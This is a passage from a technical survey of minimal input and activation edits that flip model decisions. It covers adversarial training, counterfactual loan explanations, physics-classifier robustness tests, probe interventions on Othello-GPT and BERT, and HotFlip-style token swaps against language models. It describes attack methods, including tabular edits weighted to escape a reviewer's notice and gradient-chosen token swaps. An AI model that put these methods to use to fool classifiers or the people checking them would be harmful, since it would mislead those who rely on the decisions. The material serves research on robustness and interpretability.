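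*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to represent. The features that networks dropped had more interference on average than those they kept. The kept features tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions, which minimises interference with other features.

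### Why some edits look like noise and others like another class

When magnified, the edits that flip an ordinary deep network's decision usually look like noise, whereas those that flip an adversarially trained network's decision often add recognisable parts of the new class. This is partly because adversarially trained networks need larger edits, which are easier to see, but the direction of the edits also changes. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that adversarial training made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret.

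The two-feature example shows how this can happen. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for two normally distributed classes, training against L2 changes makes the classifier behave as if every variance v were larger:

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

λ gets smaller as the permitted change grows. At λ = 10, the variance of x₁ rises from 1 to 1.19, while that of x₂ rises from 0.0001 to 0.103, about a thousandfold. The weights change from 1 and 10 to 0.84 and 0.01. For an input at (1, 0), the shortest edit was (−0.01, −0.1), almost entirely in the feature that barely varies. It is now about (−1, −0.01), which points straight from one class's average toward the other's.

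*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposes the same idea for deep networks, conjecturing that if adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, the gradient will lie along the data manifold and edits will stay close to natural images. In its measurements, training against a stronger attack brought the edited images closer to the manifold.

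High frequencies don't fully explain why ordinary edits look like noise. For an ordinary ImageNet network, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the boundary was much closer in a small set of low-frequency directions than in a high-frequency set of the same size. An unrestricted edit can combine small changes at many frequencies, and the mixture can look like noise. Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary most at high frequencies, where that distance was already far greater than the size of the changes used in training.

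After adversarial training, the edits that flip a decision resemble the new class. Neither pockets nor a purely dimensional explanation accounts for this, so it counts against both. It doesn't help much in choosing among the other explanations, because removing a tilt, dropping non-robust features, deepening the dimples and reducing interference would all force an edit to change something people can see.

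### Which explanations can hold together

A pocket and a broad error region can't both explain the same edit, but a network could contain both. Nakkiran's examples suggest that some errors are peculiar to one network. However, Nakkiran had to construct those examples deliberately, while ordinary searches find edits that often transfer to other networks.

Overfitting and useful non-robust features also conflict as explanations, because a pattern that exists only in the training set cannot help on new images. They conflict for any one component of an edit, but a single edit may contain components of both kinds. At least part of the change made by the edits in the relabelling experiment was useful. Tilting is compatible with either cause, since it describes only the position of the boundary.

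The dimpled-manifold model is a rival to the flat, tilted-boundary explanation because they disagree about where the boundary lies away from the border between classes. The dimpled-manifold model conflicts with the non-robust features explanation only if directions off the data manifold carry no information about the class.

Superposition and non-robust features are more compatible than the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper suggests. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, while superposition is a way for a network to store what it has learned. A network could learn many non-robust features, store them in overlapping directions and end up with a tilted boundary that is close to linear over short distances. On present evidence, this combination fits more of the results than any single explanation, but nobody has measured how much each part shortens the edits needed to flip a large image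 classifier's decision.

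## The same edit as an explanation and inside a network

A boundary edit can also serve as an explanation. Someone refused a loan may want to know the smallest change to their circumstances that would have reversed the decision. Researchers apply the same search to the numbers inside a network to find out what those numbers represent and whether the network uses them.

### What would have had to differ

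Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a refused loan applicant what would have secured the loan, for example an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. They call this a counterfactual explanation. It can help a person understand a decision, contest it or plan for the next one, without knowing how the model works.

To find one, they look for an input x′ that is close to the original x and has a desired score y′. Their objective closely resembles that of the penalty methods:

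counterfactual: d(x, x′) + λ(f(x′) − y′)²
penalty method: ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(g(x′), 0)

Here d is a distance, f is the model's score, and λ plays the same role as c. The search raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. The gradient of the squared term shrinks as the score approaches its target, so the edit falls slightly short of the target at any finite λ. In the straight-line example, with squared L2 length as the distance and a target margin of 0, the edit has length 1.92 at λ = 1 and 1.99 at λ = 10. The penalty method reaches 2 exactly at c = 0.8.

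Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, so it can end at different local minima. Local minima make it harder to measure the distance to the boundary, but each one may be a different way to get the loan, and a choice of several can be more useful than the nearest.

### Explanation or attack?

Wachter and colleagues describe DeepFool's edit as a counterfactual under another name. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) asks why a counterfactual seems to explain a decision while an adversarial example seems to expose a fault, if the searches for them are formally equivalent.

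Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the essential difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual only has to receive a different decision. If the applicant with £45,000 would repay the loan, the approval is correct and the edit is not adversarial. The test requires knowing the true class of the edited input. A viewer can identify it for a photograph, but nobody may know whether a hypothetical borrower would repay.

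Freiesleben considers closeness less essential, though it affects what an explanation means. Suppose a higher income alone would have been enough to reverse a decision, but the search returns a higher income and a different gender. This edit reverses the decision, but the applicant may wrongly conclude that the change of gender was necessary. Any search that misses the shortest edit can mislead in this way. Restoring each changed feature in turn is a simple way to check whether the new decision stands without that change.

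Many researchers also require counterfactuals to be plausible and actionable. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) calls a counterfactual plausible if it almost certainly belongs to the distribution of real inputs in the target class. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) suggests measuring this with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct typical inputs and reconstructs unusual ones poorly. That measure depends on another network, which could also be wrong about some inputs.

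Actionability restricts which features can change, and by how much. If the first coordinate in the straight-line example were the applicant's age, the shortest permitted edit would be (0, 2.5) instead of (1.2, 1.6).

*Counterfactual Training* uses one search to produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. It stores unfinished counterfactuals from partway through the search and trains the model on them as adversarial examples. It also trains the model so that finished counterfactuals resemble real members of the target class, as edits that flip an adversarially trained network's decision often do.

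*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. It also derives upper limits on the distance between their solutions and checks these limits on several real datasets.

### The nearest edit depends on the scale

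Income in pounds and age in years have no common unit, so measuring distance across both requires choosing how many pounds count as much as one year. A common choice is to divide each change by how much that feature usually varies.

Suppose the first coordinate in the example g = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ varies twice as much as the second. The weighted length is √((d₁/2)² + d₂²). Substituting d₁ = 2u turns the margin into 10 − 6u − 4d₂, and the formula for a straight boundary gives u = 60/52 and d₂ = 40/52. In the original units, the best edit changes from (1.2, 1.6) to about (2.31, 0.77). Its Euclidean length rises from 2 to 2.43, but its weighted length falls from 1.71 to 1.39.

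For scales σ_i and gradient components w_i, the general formula is

d_i = −g(x) σ_i² w_i / Σ σ_j² w_j²

Any L2 search can find such edits if we divide each input by its scale before the search and multiply the edit by the same scale afterwards.

Under a weighted L1 norm, the weights can change which feature appears in the explanation. With equal weights, the smallest edit raises the second coordinate by 2.5, but with the weights above, it raises only the first, by 3.33.

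Wachter and colleagues recommend an L1 distance that divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their own median. They tested it on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The table shows what one Black student with a predicted score of −0.77 would need for an average prediction of 0.

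| Distance | Grade average | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared L2 | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared L2, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| L1, scaled | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Unscaled L2 treats one grade point like one exam point, and so asks for a grade average above the top of the usual four-point scale. (The printed formula for scaled L2 divides the squared change by the standard deviation. It should divide by the square of the standard deviation, or the answer still depends on the units.)

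All three edits change the student's race, which shows that the prediction depends on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an edit that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

Race is coded as 0 or 1 in these data, but the unrestricted L2 search set it to −0.3. Wachter and colleagues therefore fixed it at each value, searched over the other features and kept the closer result. This works for one or two such features, but ten yes/no features would require 1,024 searches, one for each combination. For tables that mix numbers and categories, *Fair Recourse for All* uses the Gower distance, which divides each numerical difference by the feature's range and counts any change of category as 1.

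He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TabAttackBench* that a reader can easily spot a changed value in a table, however small the change, so they also consider how many features an edit changes and how well the result fits the distribution of the data. One attack in their benchmark, LowProFool, multiplies each change by the feature's correlation with the outcome, which penalises changes to the features a reviewer would probably check. Weights of 0.5 and 1 would give the same edit as above, (2.31, 0.77). A counterfactual can use the same weighting to favour features the applicant can change.

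### Changes within measurement error

In physics, the natural scale is often the uncertainty of a measurement. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, test classifiers of particle data by minimising

(1/N) Σ ((x′_i − x_i)/σ_i)² + β(f(x′) − t)²

where σ_i is the uncertainty of the i-th of N values, f is the softmax score of the class first predicted, and t is the score to aim for, usually 0. The weight β is normally 1. An attack parameter s multiplies all the uncertainties, and the researchers raise it to see when the class flips.

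Unlike a minimum-norm search, MiniFool may leave the class unchanged. Lowering the score from 1 to 0 reduces the second term by at most 1, so a flip lowers the objective only if the root mean square change is less than one (scaled) uncertainty.

Flek and colleagues applied MiniFool to data from IceCube, a neutrino detector with 5,160 light sensors in the Antarctic ice. In 2024, IceCube researchers reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, with 0.5 false candidates expected. With an assumed uncertainty of 10% in each recorded signal, MiniFool flipped the classification of one candidate at s = 1. The other six flipped only at around s = 10, which corresponds to uncertainties as large as the signals themselves. In simulations, events wrongly classified as tau neutrinos typically flipped at an s of about 1 or less, while real tau neutrinos required a much larger s. The candidate that flipped at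 s = 1 may therefore be false.

The same pattern appeared in simulated data from the CMS experiment at CERN, where a network identifies sprays of particles produced by b-quarks. Among 200 confident identifications, the 100 wrong ones flipped under smaller changes than the 100 correct ones. The researchers didn't know the input uncertainties and used a single scale, so s has no physical meaning in this test. On MNIST, about 80% of misclassified images received the correct label after the attack. Mickisch and colleagues had also found that misclassified images were closer to the boundary.

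Random changes are far less effective than chosen ones of the same length, so a flip at s = 1 doesn't mean that measurement error would probably cause one. A failure to flip is also ambiguous, because the only cause may be a vanishing softmax gradient.

### Editing activations through a probe

Each layer of a network passes a vector of numbers, its activations, to the next. The later layers form a classifier of this vector, so it too has a decision boundary and an output gradient. To find out what the activations represent, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. They can then test whether the network uses that property:

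1. Run the network up to the chosen layer and record its activations.
2. Choose a different value of the property.
3. Change the activations by gradient steps until the probe reports the new value, keeping all weights fixed.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations and compare the output.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. They trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, given only as lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they trained a version without the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, its error rate was 0.02%, which is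 evidence against memorisation.

The probes had to report whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Next, Li and colleagues edited the activations at the latest move so that the two-layer probe gave a different state for one square. Editing one layer wasn't enough. In the case they illustrate, the next layer restored the disc's original colour because it could still use unedited activations from earlier moves. So they repeated the edit in five successive layers.

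They tested 1,000 board positions that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. For each, they compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. The second result is particularly strong evidence that the model uses the board state, because it can't have seen those positions in training. But the search didn't penalize larger edits, so the results don't show how small an edit would have been enough.

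Linear probes failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let m be 1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then the product mt, which no linear function of m and t can compute. When discs were labelled by player instead of colour, simple vector arithmetic on the activations controlled the model's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost perfect accuracy for linear probes in the deeper layers. A linear probe with two classes has a straight boundary, so the shortest edit that flips its decision has an exact formula.

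### Why flipping the probe may not be enough

The probe's boundary can differ from the network's. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are nearly equal for every real input. The network decides by the sign of h₁, while the probe uses the sign of h₁ + 3h₂, so both give the same answer on real data. From (1, 1), the shortest edit that reaches the probe's boundary is (−0.4, −1.2), and going slightly further flips the probe's answer. The edit is an adversarial example for the probe, but it doesn't change the network's decision because h₁ is still about 0.6.

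A change in the output can also be misleading, because the edit may have altered some other property or produced activations that never occur naturally. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an intervention can change the output class through a direction that ordinary activations use only weakly.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, check edits with validation probes trained on separate data. They use these probes to measure completeness, which is how fully an edit makes the intended change, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 give 0.64.

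They tested this on BERT, a language model, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". To change the subject's grammatical number, they ran the fast gradient sign method, PGD and AutoAttack against a nonlinear probe, and compared these edits with linear methods. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear edits were more reliable in early and middle layers, and linear edits in later layers. More reliable edits had more effect on the model's behaviour.

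An edit can still fool a validation probe, since adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers trained on different data. Activations from real inputs provide a further control. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from a counterfactual input. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also controls for size by rescaling an edit to the length of a natural change in activations. If the edit works only at a much greater length, it is weak evidence about how the model normally operates.

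### Small edits in language models

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own logits instead of training a probe. It edits activations to raise the logit of a target word, such as "are", relative to that of a source word, such as "is". At the last layer, each logit is a linear function of the activations, so the smallest edit in L2 norm follows the target's weight vector minus the source's, as with any straight boundary.

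An edit chosen only to raise the target's logit can raise the source's logit more. If the target's vector is (1, 2) and the source's is (2, 5), a step of length 1 along (1, 2) raises the target's logit by 2.24 and the source's by 5.37. Even if the target overtakes the source, a third word may still have the highest logit.

Khorasani and colleagues report that their method is more reliable than earlier ones on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. But an edit that directly optimises the output will tend to change it whether or not the model represents grammatical number, so the changed word isn't evidence that it does. That evidence has to come from properties the search did not optimise. Their method also takes a set number of steps and doesn't look for the shortest edit.

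To find the edit that disturbs the model least, *FishBack* (2026) measures an edit by how much it changes the model's output probabilities instead of by its Euclidean length. For small edits, this measure is a weighted distance, as in the example with two scales, except that the weights come from the model. Under a condition on how the concept combines with other content, the edit that changes the output least overall also changes unrelated outputs least.

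Some methods apply the same rule to every input in a dataset. *MUtE* (2026) explains that the simplest adds the difference between two classes' average activations. *MidSteer* (2026) derives the least disruptive transformation that reverses the linear relationship between activations and a concept. Neither is designed to find the shortest edit for an individual input.

Similar activations don't guarantee similar behaviour. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to judge ethical dilemmas, with and without a suggestion that the person describing the situation was in the wrong. They trained a small module to imitate adding or removing the suggestion by editing activations near the middle of each model, while keeping the text of the response fixed.

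On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a module trained to match the output probabilities closed 47.8% of the gap between the two conditions. A module trained to match the activations matched them more closely but closed only 20.4% of the output gap. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, matching activations could widen the gap. The edits pointed to the question and to filler such as spaces and punctuation as carrying the suggestion's influence. Im and colleagues tested this hypothesis by patching in the model's own activations, which shifted the output probabilities toward the other condition.

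### Text has no small steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words with arbitrary identifying numbers. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so we can't search for an L2 edit to the text itself. The model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and we can search for an L2 edit to the embeddings instead. But an edited embedding will rarely match that of a real token.

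HotFlip, a method from 2018, uses the gradient to choose among real tokens. As *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes it, the estimated effect of a swap is

(new embedding − old embedding) · ∇loss

One gradient computation is enough to score every possible swap. To flip a decision, we can use the margin g in place of the loss and look for the swap that lowers g most. This can be better than choosing the token nearest to the ideal edit. In the straight-line example, suppose the only available swaps change the embedding by (1, 1) or (3, 1). The first is closer to the ideal edit, (1.2, 1.6), but leaves a margin of 3. The second brings the margin to −3, which flips the decision. In a real network, a swap may be too large for the gradient to predict its effect, so we have to confirm the result with a forward pass.

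*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives conditions for flipping the decision of a linear classifier applied to the embedding. Let γ be the distance of the classifier's score from zero, S the largest change in score per unit of movement, and r a limit on the error of the linear approximation. A move of size η can flip the decision if ηS is greater than γ + r, and cannot if ηS is less than γ − r. With γ = 10, S = 5 and r = 0.5, a move larger than 2.1 can flip the decision and a move smaller than 1.9 cannot. These conditions treat the embedding as continuous, so there may be no text that produces the required change.

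Feeding a model a blend of embeddings causes another problem, because models never see blends in training. Khorasani and colleagues found that the generated text quickly became incoherent, even without any edit to the activations. They therefore use practically unblended embeddings on the forward pass and compute gradients through a blend. Athalye and colleagues got around steps with no usable gradient in a similar way.
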